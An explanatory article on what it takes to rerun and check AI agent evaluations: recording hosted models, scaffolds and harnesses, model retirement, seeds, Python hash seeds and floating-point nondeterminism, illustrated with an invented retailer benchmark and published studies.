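# Reproducibility packages for AI agent evaluations

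## What rerunning an agent evaluation can mean

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a search function or a database, and uses what they return to decide what to do next. An agent evaluation gives an agent a list of tasks and scores the results. People use these scores to choose models and judge research, so outsiders have reason to check them, but they can't do that from the published percentage alone. A reproducibility package is the code, data, records and instructions that a team releases so that others can check its evaluation or run it again.

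Rerunning an agent evaluation can mean recalculating the published percentage from the released scores, or paying for thousands of new model calls and getting a slightly different percentage. People learn different things from the two, and a package that supports one may be useless for the other.

### From task to score

In an invented example, an online retailer tests a customer-support agent on 120 tasks. Each task consists of a written complaint and a small mock shop with accounts, orders and a refund policy. The agent uses a hosted model, which runs on its provider's machines and which the retailer accesses over the internet. Since the agent rarely behaves the same way twice, the retailer runs each task five times, for a total of 600 runs. A second language model, the judge, grades each run as a pass or a fail. It passes 432 runs, and the retailer publishes a score of 72%. The retailer's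 staff made up the complaints for 90 of the tasks. The other 30 tasks draw on real customers' tickets, which the retailer is not allowed to publish.

Suppose that in one task a customer has paid twice for the same shoes. The runner, the program that conducts the evaluation, loads the complaint and a clean copy of the shop's database, then starts the agent. The scaffold, the code around the model that makes it an agent, sends the model the complaint, instructions and a list of tools. The model issues a call to look up the order. The scaffold runs the call in the environment (here the database and the tools that act on it) and adds the result to the conversation. The model then issues a call for a refund, receives the confirmation and writes to the customer. The runner stores the trajectory, which is the ordered record of these steps, and the final state of the database. The evaluator, here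 the judge with a written rubric, marks the run as a pass or a fail, and a script averages the 600 verdicts.

The terms for these parts vary. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, calls the runner an "evaluation harness", the scaffold an "agent harness" and the evaluator a "grader". The guide also distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome, which affects what a package should store. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A judge that saw only the conversation about the shoes would have to rely on the agent's claim about the refund. Anthropic's own refund example therefore pairs a rubric with a check of the database.

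Six things can change between one run of the retailer's evaluation and the next: the model, the scaffold, the runner, the environment, the evaluator and the task set. Headlines usually name only the model ("model X scores 72%"), but the other five can change the score a great deal. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published papers. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, but the case shows that a score depends on the whole setup. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*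 that an agent's input includes the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment as well as the prompt, and that an apparent failure of the agent may be a fault in the harness.

### Why an early difference matters

An agent's actions partly determine the inputs it gets later in a task, so acting differently on a rerun can change the steps that follow. In a question-answering test, the items are independent, so question 8 stays the same even if the model words its answer to question 7 differently on a second attempt.

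Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give a definition that makes this plain. At step $k$ the model receives a context $C_k$ and generates a response $G_k$; the environment returns a response $R_k$. With a scaffold that only ever appends to the conversation, the next context is

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k,$$

where $\oplus$ means joining one text to the end of another. A difference in $G_1$ therefore sits in every context from $C_2$ onwards. It may also change which tool the agent calls, and then $R_1$ differs too.

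The researchers collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, and looked for the first token (a word or piece of a word) at which two runs of the same agent on the same bug differed. The median fell within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, runs still diverged at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next token, but the median moved from token 5 at its usual settings to token 56.

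A small difference in wording can change whether a run succeeds. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the task was to change the class that splits lists into pages in Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

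This example was chosen, and most splits will not reverse a verdict. Bjarnason and colleagues found that whole-benchmark scores from single runs of one agent ranged over 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, far less than the near-universal divergence of the texts might suggest. They expect longer tasks to amplify the effect but leave testing this to future work. A rerun will almost certainly produce different trajectories, but its average score may well be close to the original.

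### Five operations

What an outsider can learn depends on how much of the evaluation they do anew.

| Operation | Input from the package | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing tables | Stored scores | The arithmetic |
| Rescoring | Stored trajectories and the evaluator | The scores |
| Fresh rerun | Tasks, scaffold, runner, environment, evaluator | Trajectories and scores |
| Rebuilding the tasks | Source data and construction rules | The task set |
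| Repeating the study on new tasks | The method, perhaps some of the code | Tasks, trajectories and scores |

Recomputing the tables takes almost no time or computation. The outsider runs the analysis script on the retailer's 600 stored verdicts and checks whether the result is 72%. A match rules out errors between the verdicts and the published table, such as a wrong denominator or missing runs, but it is no evidence that any particular verdict is correct.

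The outsider needs the trajectories for that. Rescoring applies an evaluator to them without running the agent again, and a match shows that the evaluator produces the reported scores from those records. The outsider can also try a different evaluator or read a disputed run. How much these checks reveal depends on what the records contain. Kim and Lee (2026) examined 216 runs that their evaluator had marked as failures on *BTS-AgentBench*, a benchmark built from sensor data in buildings. In 202 of them, the stored tool calls and intermediate steps exposed failed requirements that a check of the final answer alone would have missed.

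Rescoring is harder when a model acts as judge, because running it again requires new model calls and may produce different verdicts. The package can supply the old verdicts instead, but then an outsider only recomputes tables. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personal assistants, offers something in between. Its archive holds frozen reviews by AI judges and the recorded actions, which an outsider can replay in the archived simulator to reproduce the scores without calling a model. According to the archive's verification records, all 144 main trajectories passed their checks. Replaying actions this way is a useful form of rescoring when the evaluator inspects the environment's final state.

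The retailer's 30 confidential tasks are a problem even at this stage. They account for 150 of the 600 trajectories, so an outsider can rescore at most 450. If the judge passed 342 of the public runs and 90 of the confidential ones, a flawless rescoring gives 76%. That figure won't appear in the retailer's results unless the retailer reported the two groups separately.

A fresh rerun means running the agent again. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in agents that handle workspace tasks, describes four steps: validate the list of cases and resources; start the recorded scaffold with its model and services and run each case in a fresh container (an isolated software environment); export the results and apply the verifier; and generate the tables. A reproduction report should then name the versions of the case package, container, harness, adapter, analysis code and result archive. This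 list omits the model, which is the item an outsider can control least when it is hosted.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) handles this difficulty carefully. The researchers tested whether some earlier gains and losses on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games would recur. For three series of harnesses, they ran the starting version and a later version three times each on 20 games, and they checked the software, settings and environment against the original evaluations. They still compared the new runs only with each other, because they could not rule out changes on the provider's side since August. Rerunning an evaluation on a hosted model shows an outsider what it yields today. If the result differs from the published one, the rerun alone is not enough to determine whether someone made a mistake or the provider changed the model.

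Rebuilding the tasks tests an earlier stage of the evaluation. Kim and Lee distinguish selection replay, which reruns the rules that picked the tasks out of the candidates, from artifact replay, which recomputes each chosen task and its reference answer from the sensor data. They regenerated their released files byte for byte from frozen inputs. Such a match shows that the tasks and answers follow from the data by the stated rules. It doesn't show how any agent performs, and Kim and Lee say that artifact replay does not regenerate a model's outputs. Nobody outside the retailer can rebuild the 30 tasks whose source tickets stay private.

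These reruns all use the original 120 complaints, which may be unrepresentative. An outsider who writes 120 new complaints and gets a similar score has evidence for the broader claim that the agent can resolve complaints of this kind. A different score is harder to interpret, because the new complaints might be more difficult. Kim and Lee applied their construction method, with some local adaptation, to a second body of data from heating systems and produced 204 further episodes. That supports the generality of the method, but only running an agent on both sets can show whether its score carries over.

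### Exact and statistical agreement

Each operation ends in a comparison, which needs a standard for agreement. Two files agree exactly if all their bytes are identical, which a computer can test by comparing their hashes (short codes calculated from the files' contents). Two sets of runs agree statistically if their results differ no more than repeated runs of the same set-up would.

Recomputed tables should match exactly if both sides use the same rounding rule. Rescored trajectories should also match exactly if the evaluator is an ordinary deterministic program, as should tasks rebuilt from frozen data by fixed rules. Exact agreement should not be required when a model does the judging or when the agent is run again. If a second set of 600 runs gave the retailer 70%, the two-point gap would be unsurprising given the ranges that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, but judging it properly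 would require an estimate of the variation in this particular evaluation.

Even without new model calls, "the same result" can mean several things. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. With the declared settings restored, 42 replays matched the archive on printed output, database changes and verdict. The number rose to 66 when printed output was ignored, and to 70 when only the verdict and the count of passed and failed tests were compared. The remaining case was unresolved.

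The 24 runs between 42 and 66 printed text that differed only in the expiry of login tokens. A strict text comparison would have rejected them although their checked end states were right. In the four runs between 66 and 70, the databases did contain different rows, but the verdict was unchanged. The verdict is also a fairly lenient test here, since all of these runs had originally failed. Liu and Lu conclude that neither exact bytes nor the overall score is always the better standard, and that a claim of fidelity should name what was compared and at what stage.

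Nakajima (2026) goes further in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* and separates seven claims that people make with the word "replay", from identical bytes to an identical outside world. Two of his distinctions matter for agents in particular. First, two runs can reach the same decision by different paths, as when both refund the shoes but only one checks the policy first. Second, a system that serves recorded model replies can re-execute a run perfectly, but this doesn't show what the model would reply if asked again.

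### The ACM's terms

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer science journals and conference proceedings, has official terms for some kinds of rerun. It awards badges to papers whose materials have passed a review. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can obtain the same result with the authors' artifacts, and replicability means that an independent group can obtain it with artifacts developed completely independently.

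In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" on the advice of a standards body, to match usage in other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). The new definitions apply to badges from 15 May 2020, so the two terms need some care in older papers.

By these definitions, the retailer's five runs per task test repeatability. An outside team that uses the retailer's package to recompute the tables, rescore the trajectories, rebuild the tasks or rerun the agent is testing reproducibility. A team that writes its own tasks, scaffold and evaluator is attempting a replication. If a team writes new tasks but uses the retailer's scaffold, its work falls between reproducibility and replication, and the ACM has no term for it.

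This mapping awkwardly puts four operations under "reproducibility", and only the fresh rerun takes a new measurement of the agent. The ACM took its concepts from metrology, the science of measurement, where reproducing a result means measuring again. Its wording for computational work nevertheless lets a recalculated average count as the same result from the authors' artifacts. Its standard of agreement is more helpful. *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the first version of the ACM's badge rules, says that results must agree within a tolerance suited to the kind of experiment, not exactly, and that any differences should not change the paper's main claims.

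So readers learn very little from the claim that an agent evaluation is "reproducible" unless it specifies the operation and the tolerance. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) asks researchers who work with agents to declare what others can and cannot reproduce, and what prevents them. The retailer would declare that outsiders can recompute every table, rescore 450 of the 600 trajectories, and rerun 90 of the 120 tasks while the provider keeps the model available.

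## Recording the model and its scaffold

To rerun the retailer's 90 public tasks, an outsider has to use the same model and the same scaffold, which is the code around the model. The name "Model X" is not enough to identify either, because a provider may serve several versions under one name and the name doesn't describe the scaffold.

### What identifies a hosted model

Nobody outside the provider can inspect a hosted model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and computes with. A team can only describe such a model indirectly, by what it requested, where and when it sent the request, and what came back. The retailer's record might look like this, with invented entries:

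| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested name | model-x |
| Name the provider returned | model-x-2026-05-12 |
| Endpoint | The provider's own API |
| Access dates | 3 to 9 June 2026, with a time for each call |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, the rest at default |
| Reasoning effort | Medium |
| Output limit | 16,000 tokens per call |
| Safeguards | Standard business account, default filters |
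| Fallback model | None |

An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another, and the endpoint is the address that receives them. Reasoning effort sets how much the model reasons before it answers. The output limit caps the length of the model's output. On many APIs, hidden reasoning counts towards this limit, so a run at high effort may end before any answer appears.

A team cannot always access all of these values. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested whether models decide hiring, lending and medical cases differently when only the person's name changes. They report that their client program exposed neither the temperature nor a random seed for the hosted models. Writing "not exposed" is more useful than leaving a blank, because an outsider can't tell from a blank whether the team used the default or forgot to record the value.

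The record should include safeguards because a provider's filters may block a request that the model would have answered. It should also include the account's access level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two access tiers for approved security specialists, and someone without approval may be unable to repeat an evaluation that relied on one of them. A fallback model takes over when the first model refuses or is overloaded. If the retailer's set-up had one, its 72% would combine results from both models, and separating them would require a log of which model answered each call.

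*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), a framework that automatically records the first two items in the table. It lets researchers change one component of an agent, such as its instructions or its memory of the user, and compare the results. For every run, it stores both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported, so researchers can see in the log if the reported name changes partway through a study. However, the reported name is only the provider's label, and nobody outside the provider can check it against the weights.

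### How a name comes to mean another model

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can move from one snapshot to another. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release. A scaffold that sent the same request to an alias twice, a week apart, could therefore reach two different snapshots. No error would appear, and a team that had stored only the alias could not tell afterwards whether the snapshot had changed.

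The format of a model's name doesn't show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the fixed names of models before the 4.6 generation end in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. From the 4.6 generation onwards, fixed names have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these dateless names can later point to a different snapshot, though the mistake is easy to make given the earlier naming. A team can avoid the problem by requesting the fixed name. If it has used an alias, it can look up the model the alias currently points to through an Anthropic API call, which returns the model's unique identifier and release time.

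The service can change even when the model name is fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights constant but may change the software around them, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Access dates are the only entry in the record relevant to these changes, and they don't let an outsider restore the old software.

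Researchers have known since the early days of hosted chatbots that a model's behavior can change over time. Hagar cites *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) as the reason for logging both names. TRACE can also run its trials in a random order, so that if the provider changes the model during data collection, the change affects all experimental conditions roughly equally. With a fixed order, the change might affect only one condition and be mistaken for an experimental effect.

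AgentFairBench shows how easily a careful team can end up with an incomplete record. The traces that Morla and colleagues collected in June 2026 list the model as claude-haiku-4-5, which they describe as a versioned name. Under Anthropic's rules it is an alias, because Haiku 4.5 predates the 4.6 generation. Their hosted traces from August contain only a model tier, because the client accepted a tier and did not return the identifier behind it. These hosted traces would not meet the team's own leaderboard rules, which require submitters to give the full identifier, endpoint and access date, and do not allow aliases.

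How much a vague model name matters depends on the claim. AgentFairBench mainly compares answers to the same profile under different names, and the client framed the request identically each time, so the vagueness has little effect on that comparison. It is a bigger problem for the noise estimate, which the researchers get by repeating identical calls, some in June and others in August. If the model changed in between, part of the measured noise is drift, and the traces can't rule that out.

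### When the provider retires a snapshot

A fixed model name works only until the provider shuts down the snapshot. OpenAI has scheduled gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16 to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 and 20 months after the dates in their names. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. In August 2025, the standard minimum notice in Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* was six months. A year later, Anthropic promised at least 60 days, and peer review can easily take longer than that. After the notice period, requests to the model return an error.

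The endpoint affects how long a rerun stays possible. Anthropic scheduled the retirement of Claude 3 Haiku on its own API for 20 April 2026, while Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* listed the model as available to existing customers until 23 August. Anthropic had told customers that snapshots with the same date were identical on all platforms, so an outside researcher who was already a customer there had four more months to run the same weights, though the software around them could still differ.

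Researchers have few options after a model is shut down. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date.

When a model is retired, the obvious fallback is a newer one, but a package that told users to take "the recommended replacement" would lead them to different models depending on when they read it. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Clarification needed*, gives gpt-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, whereas OpenAI now recommends gpt-6.1-sol. In the same thread, after OpenAI announced that it would retire a snapshot of GPT-5 mini, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working and what it would then point to. OpenAI now lists the snapshot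 and the alias for shutdown on the same day.

If the retailer's provider retires model X, no one can rerun the evaluation on it. If the judge, also a hosted model, is retired too, outsiders can't use it to rescore the public trajectories either. They could run a successor to model X in the old scaffold, but the results would describe the successor rather than model X.

The retailer can make that substitute more informative by running the 90 public tasks on both model X and its successor during the notice period and publishing both sets of results. OpenAI similarly advises customers who are changing models to send representative requests to both and compare the outputs. If an outsider later runs the successor and gets a score close to the one the retailer published for it, that is decent evidence that the scaffold, the tasks and the judge still work as they did, even though nobody can call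 model X any more. OpenAI's API also has a field for a model's shutdown date, which a team can copy into its package so that readers know how long they can rerun the evaluation on that model.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy that no provider can switch off. A hash of each weight file identifies the version exactly. A repository name is a less reliable record, because the owner can replace the files without changing the name.

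The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and converts them into the numbers that the model takes as input, needs its own hash. Many models also come with a chat template, which combines the system prompt, messages and tool definitions into a single text. A different template gives the same weights a different input, which often degrades tool calls first.

Numerical precision is the number of bits used per weight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, and users often compress them to eight or four so the model fits on a smaller machine. This compression, called quantization, changes the weights and may change the model's behaviour. A hash of the original files does not identify a compressed copy, so the record should contain the hash of the files the team actually loaded and the compression method.

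The serving engine, commonly vLLM or llama.cpp, is the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Versions of an engine may differ in their default sampling settings, the order of their arithmetic and how they recognise a tool call in the model's output. The last difference is a particular risk for agents. If the engine fails to recognise the call for the customer's refund, the scaffold receives ordinary text, no refund happens and the judge fails the run, even though the model issued the call. If the team runs the model itself, the package should therefore name the engine, its version, its launch settings and the hardware. If the team rents an open model from a hosting company, the company chooses the precision and the engine, and the team can record only what it can learn from outside.

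Morla and colleagues ran one model themselves, a quantized copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each run they stored a digest, a hash that identifies the served weights. They call this model the only one in their study that a third party can reproduce bit for bit. That claim is too strong on their own evidence, since three identical requests to a local model at temperature zero produced two different actions. A matching digest confirms that the weights are the same but doesn't guarantee the same output. They rightly warn that any difference between this model and the hosted ones could come from the vendor, the model's size, the quantization or the serving software.

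### What to keep of the scaffold

Teams sometimes describe their scaffold incorrectly, even though they usually have its code, which should make it easier to record than the model. An earlier draft of the AgentFairBench paper presented one condition as a pipeline of two agents that pass work to each other, when it was a single model call that asked the model to imagine a panel of two. The draft also described a condition as tool use although no tool ran, and it named the wrong client program for the pilot. Morla and colleagues corrected these errors. Their appendix now prints the exact instructions, which a script extracts from the code that collected the data, so readers can see what the model was asked to do.

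The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives before the task. A package should contain it as the model received it, after the scaffold filled in any variables. The prompt in Hagar's experiment gives the conversation's date as 9 October 2026. If the scaffold had inserted the current date instead, a rerun a year later would have used a different prompt. Prompts stored on a provider's servers are riskier still. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its reusable prompt objects and told developers to move the text into their own code, so a package that contains only the identifier of such a prompt will lose the text.

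Text can also reach the model from the researcher's own computer. TRACE uses Pi, an open-source scaffold that by default looks for instruction files, installed skills and extensions on the machine where it runs. So two researchers using the same version of Pi could test different agents without knowing it. Hagar turned this search off, fixed the version at 0.85.1 and logged whatever each session loaded.

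Hagar's experiment shows how little text it takes to change an agent's behaviour. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results available for each question. In some conditions, a hidden message before the question said that the user liked to read a certain publisher. Over 3,000 trials, such a message raised the share of answers that cited the publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A message about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect on average, so the content mattered, not just the presence of a message. Hagar cautions that the findings may not carry over to commercial products. That hardly matters for record-keeping, because an outsider who had the question, the model and the search results but not the hidden message could not have reproduced these answers.

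Tool definitions are the names, descriptions and parameters that the scaffold sends to the model. Hagar cites earlier studies in which agents chose a tool more often when its description was longer or more positive. In the retailer's task about the shoes, a refund tool whose description mentions duplicate payments gives the agent a strong hint. The package should therefore include the definitions word for word. TRACE saves the complete request before each model call, including the prompt, conversation and tool definitions. This takes more space than storing the parts separately, but it records exactly how the scaffold combined them.

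Retry rules specify what happens when a call fails. Repeating a request after a malformed answer gives the agent another attempt at the task, an advantage it doesn't get from a retry after a network error. If the retailer's scaffold discards a garbled refund call and asks again, the fault doesn't appear in the final score, whereas a stricter scaffold would count it as a failure. Either policy is defensible if the package states it. Morla and colleagues record a failed or malformed reply as an empty decision and do not retry immediately. When someone runs the collection script again, it requests only the missing cases, and the analysis reports how many duplicate entries it dropped.

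The step budget limits how long the agent may continue. Hagar allowed each trial eight model calls, two retries and five minutes. Unlike a call limit, a time limit allows less work when the provider responds slowly, so the same agent may run out of time more often when the service is busy. The log should show which limit, if any, ended each run.

### One model in two harnesses

Context management determines what the model still sees of its earlier work. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, whose rules the player must discover, it made a larger difference than most changes of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results in two harnesses, which ARC Prize published on the same day in September 2026. The harnesses used the same games but had different scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses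 to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

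The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best result and come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap is 35.9 points at the maximum setting and 45.1 points at high. The table also shows that harness and effort interact, so an outsider could not predict the score from either one alone. The score depends heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness, though more effort did not always help ("low" did worse than "none"). In the Provider Adapter harness, effort hardly matters.

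OpenAI had described the likely mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness that ARC Prize then used deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The formula for an agent's context given earlier assumed a scaffold that only ever appends. To describe this harness, split the model's response $G_k$ into private reasoning $P_k$ and visible output $V_k$. The next context is then

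$$C_{k+1} = T(C_k \oplus V_k \oplus R_k),$$

where $T$ removes the oldest messages when the text is too long. $P_k$ never enters the next context, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from its past moves and brief notes. With both of OpenAI's settings on, the context becomes

$$C_{k+1} = S(C_k \oplus P_k \oplus V_k \oplus R_k),$$

where $S$ condenses the conversation when it grows too long. The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

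OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's later measurements on Astra show an effect in the same direction. Neither publication shows how much each setting contributes, because the reported comparisons change both together.

Leaving out the harness has already misled readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

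OpenAI recommends comparing models using evaluations run with its production settings. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models behind the same minimal interface, and the other harness to measure how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. It will report both scores, with labels. Reporting both seems the better policy, though the shared interface puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness partly measures how well they perform without it. The other score is more useful to customers who will use the provider's features.

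The Provider Adapter harness limits reproducibility, however, because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. With OpenAI's API, a scaffold can retain that reasoning by sending the identifier of the previous response. Even a complete log of requests then contains the identifier in place of the reasoning, which the scaffold never received. The package can state which settings were on and include every visible message, but an outsider cannot rebuild the context in which the model chose its next move.

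## Seeds, repeated runs and the randomness that remains

An outsider who sends the same model the same context from the same scaffold may still get a different reply. Some of the difference comes from random numbers that the software draws on purpose, and a package can record how to reproduce them. The rest comes from arithmetic and timing, which a team can sometimes control, though doing so has drawbacks. Otherwise, the team has to run the evaluation several times and report how much the results vary.

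### What a seed fixes

A program gets its random numbers from a generator, a formula that produces a long sequence from one starting number, the seed. The same generator with the same seed produces the same sequence, so anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draws. This works only if the program makes its draws in the same order. A single extra draw early in a rerun shifts all the later ones by one place.

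An agent run usually contains several sources of random draws:

| Source | What it decides | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task order | Which tasks run first, and which run side by side | A stored list or a seed |
| Simulated world | Starting data, such as the orders in a mock shop, and later events | A world seed |
| Simulated user | What the user writes back to the agent | The user model's settings, and a seed if its API takes one |
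| Scaffold | The order of the tools in the prompt, identifiers, delays before a retry | Seeds for the scaffold's libraries |
| Model sampler | The next token | A seed for each request, if the API takes one |
| Evaluator | A judging model's verdict | The judge's settings, and a seed if its API takes one |

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) evaluates coding agents with one language model playing the developer and others acting as judges. The simulated developer, which may be relaxed or "toxic", writes its messages in response to what the agent does. If only the agent's model were seeded, the outputs of the developer and the judges could still vary between runs.

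Each source of randomness should have its own seed. If the retailer's mock shop and its scaffold shared a random number generator, a random delay before a retry would use up a number, and the next customer in the shop might get a different order history.

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that play the video game Minecraft benefit from earlier experience, and it records a world seed and an agent seed separately for every run. In the main comparison, the world seed is always 31 and the agent seeds run from 5100 to 5104. All four conditions use the same five pairs, so an easier map can't explain a difference between conditions. The records also contain labels such as "seed0", which only identify the runs, so entering 0 as the seed would produce a different run.

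With one world seed, the results measure variation between runs on one map but don't show how the agent would perform on others. The agent seed controls only part of the agent's randomness. The runner seeds Python and two numerical libraries on the researchers' side, but the agent's plans come from an OpenAI model behind an API, and the planner calls don't specify a temperature.

On a short task about types of wood, relevant experience changed the share of completed stages by 0, +0.5, −0.5, −1 and +1 across the five agent seeds. The average change is zero, but a team that had run only the last seed would have reported a perfect transfer of skill.

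### Python's hash seed

Some randomness comes from code that doesn't call a random number generator. Python converts text into numbers, called hashes, to find items quickly in memory. Unlike the file hashes described earlier, which depend only on a file's bytes, these also depend on a secret value that by default changes every time Python starts. The secret value affects the order in which Python goes through a set (an unordered collection) and any seed that a programmer computes with the built-in hash function. Python's usual command for seeding random numbers does not change this value. A team has to fix it with a setting called PYTHONHASHSEED before the program starts.

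*Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026), a benchmark for managing energy in homes, lists among its limitations that parts of its data-generation code derive seeds from Python's hash, so two runs with the same settings may use different seeds.

Suppose a benchmark simulates several apps and seeds each one with the scenario's seed plus the hash of the app's name. If the scenario's seed is 7 and the hash of "email" is 4,102 in one run, the email app starts from 4,109. In another run the hash is 9,655, so the app starts from 9,662. Both logs show seed 7, but the email app draws different random numbers in each run, and the model may receive different tool results. Setting PYTHONHASHSEED would make future runs repeatable, but nobody can repair the existing logs, because Python doesn't save the secret it used to compute the hashes.

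*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) measured how much the hash seed can change an agent's results. It ran seven agents on 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, which tests whether an attacker can get an agent to use a malicious tool. The benchmark's code passes the tool list through a Python set, so the hash seed determines where in the list the malicious tool appears. Two runs with the same hash seed on the same server were identical for every agent. A different hash seed changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but the overall success rate of the attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The measured effect of one defence was 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another.

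A team that fixes a single hash seed gets repeatable results but cannot see how much those results depend on the seed. Giving each repeated run its own recorded hash seed is better, and removing the dependence is better still. Bounite and Iklassov replaced the set's order with one computed from a recorded key, and after that the hash seed no longer changed any verdict.

When code derives seeds from Python's hash, *Energy Vision–Language–Action* recommends using a stable hash function, setting explicit seeds for every generator and recording PYTHONHASHSEED. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025), a physics collaboration's working rules, recommends computing each seed from the name of the data set with a stable hash. Different data sets then get different seeds, and readers have less reason to suspect that someone chose a seed because it gave favorable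 results.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature 0, the sampler makes no random draws, so a seed has no effect on sampling. The model's scores for the candidate tokens can still differ between runs because rounding errors can vary.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

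A model's scores depend on an enormous number of such sums, and their order can depend on how busy the server is. Serving engines process requests from many users together, in a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the effect with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone, the graphics processor (GPU) divides the sum between two of its units and computes

$$(a+b)+(c+d).$$

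In a batch of four requests there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, and the same sum becomes

$$((a+b)+c)+d.$$

The token scores in the retailer's run about the shoes may therefore vary slightly with how many other people are using the model at the time.

Usually the model still picks the same token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again with ordinary batching. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most outputs stopped matching almost at once, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

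The two Django runs described earlier both used temperature 0, but their outputs diverged at token 94, before either had called a tool. The environment can't have caused that divergence, so the cause was almost certainly the inference software.

When an agent uses tools, timing causes further differences. If it requests a purchase record and the refund policy at the same time, the scaffold may add the results to the conversation in the order they arrive, and a slow database can reverse them. Agents that operate a computer from screenshots are especially sensitive to timing. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built an interface that returns a screenshot 2 to 28 milliseconds after an action, compared with two to three seconds for common systems. In one run, an agent opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot without it. The next screenshot, 5.8 seconds later, showed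 the window, although the agent had done nothing in between. Even a deterministic model would respond differently to these two images.

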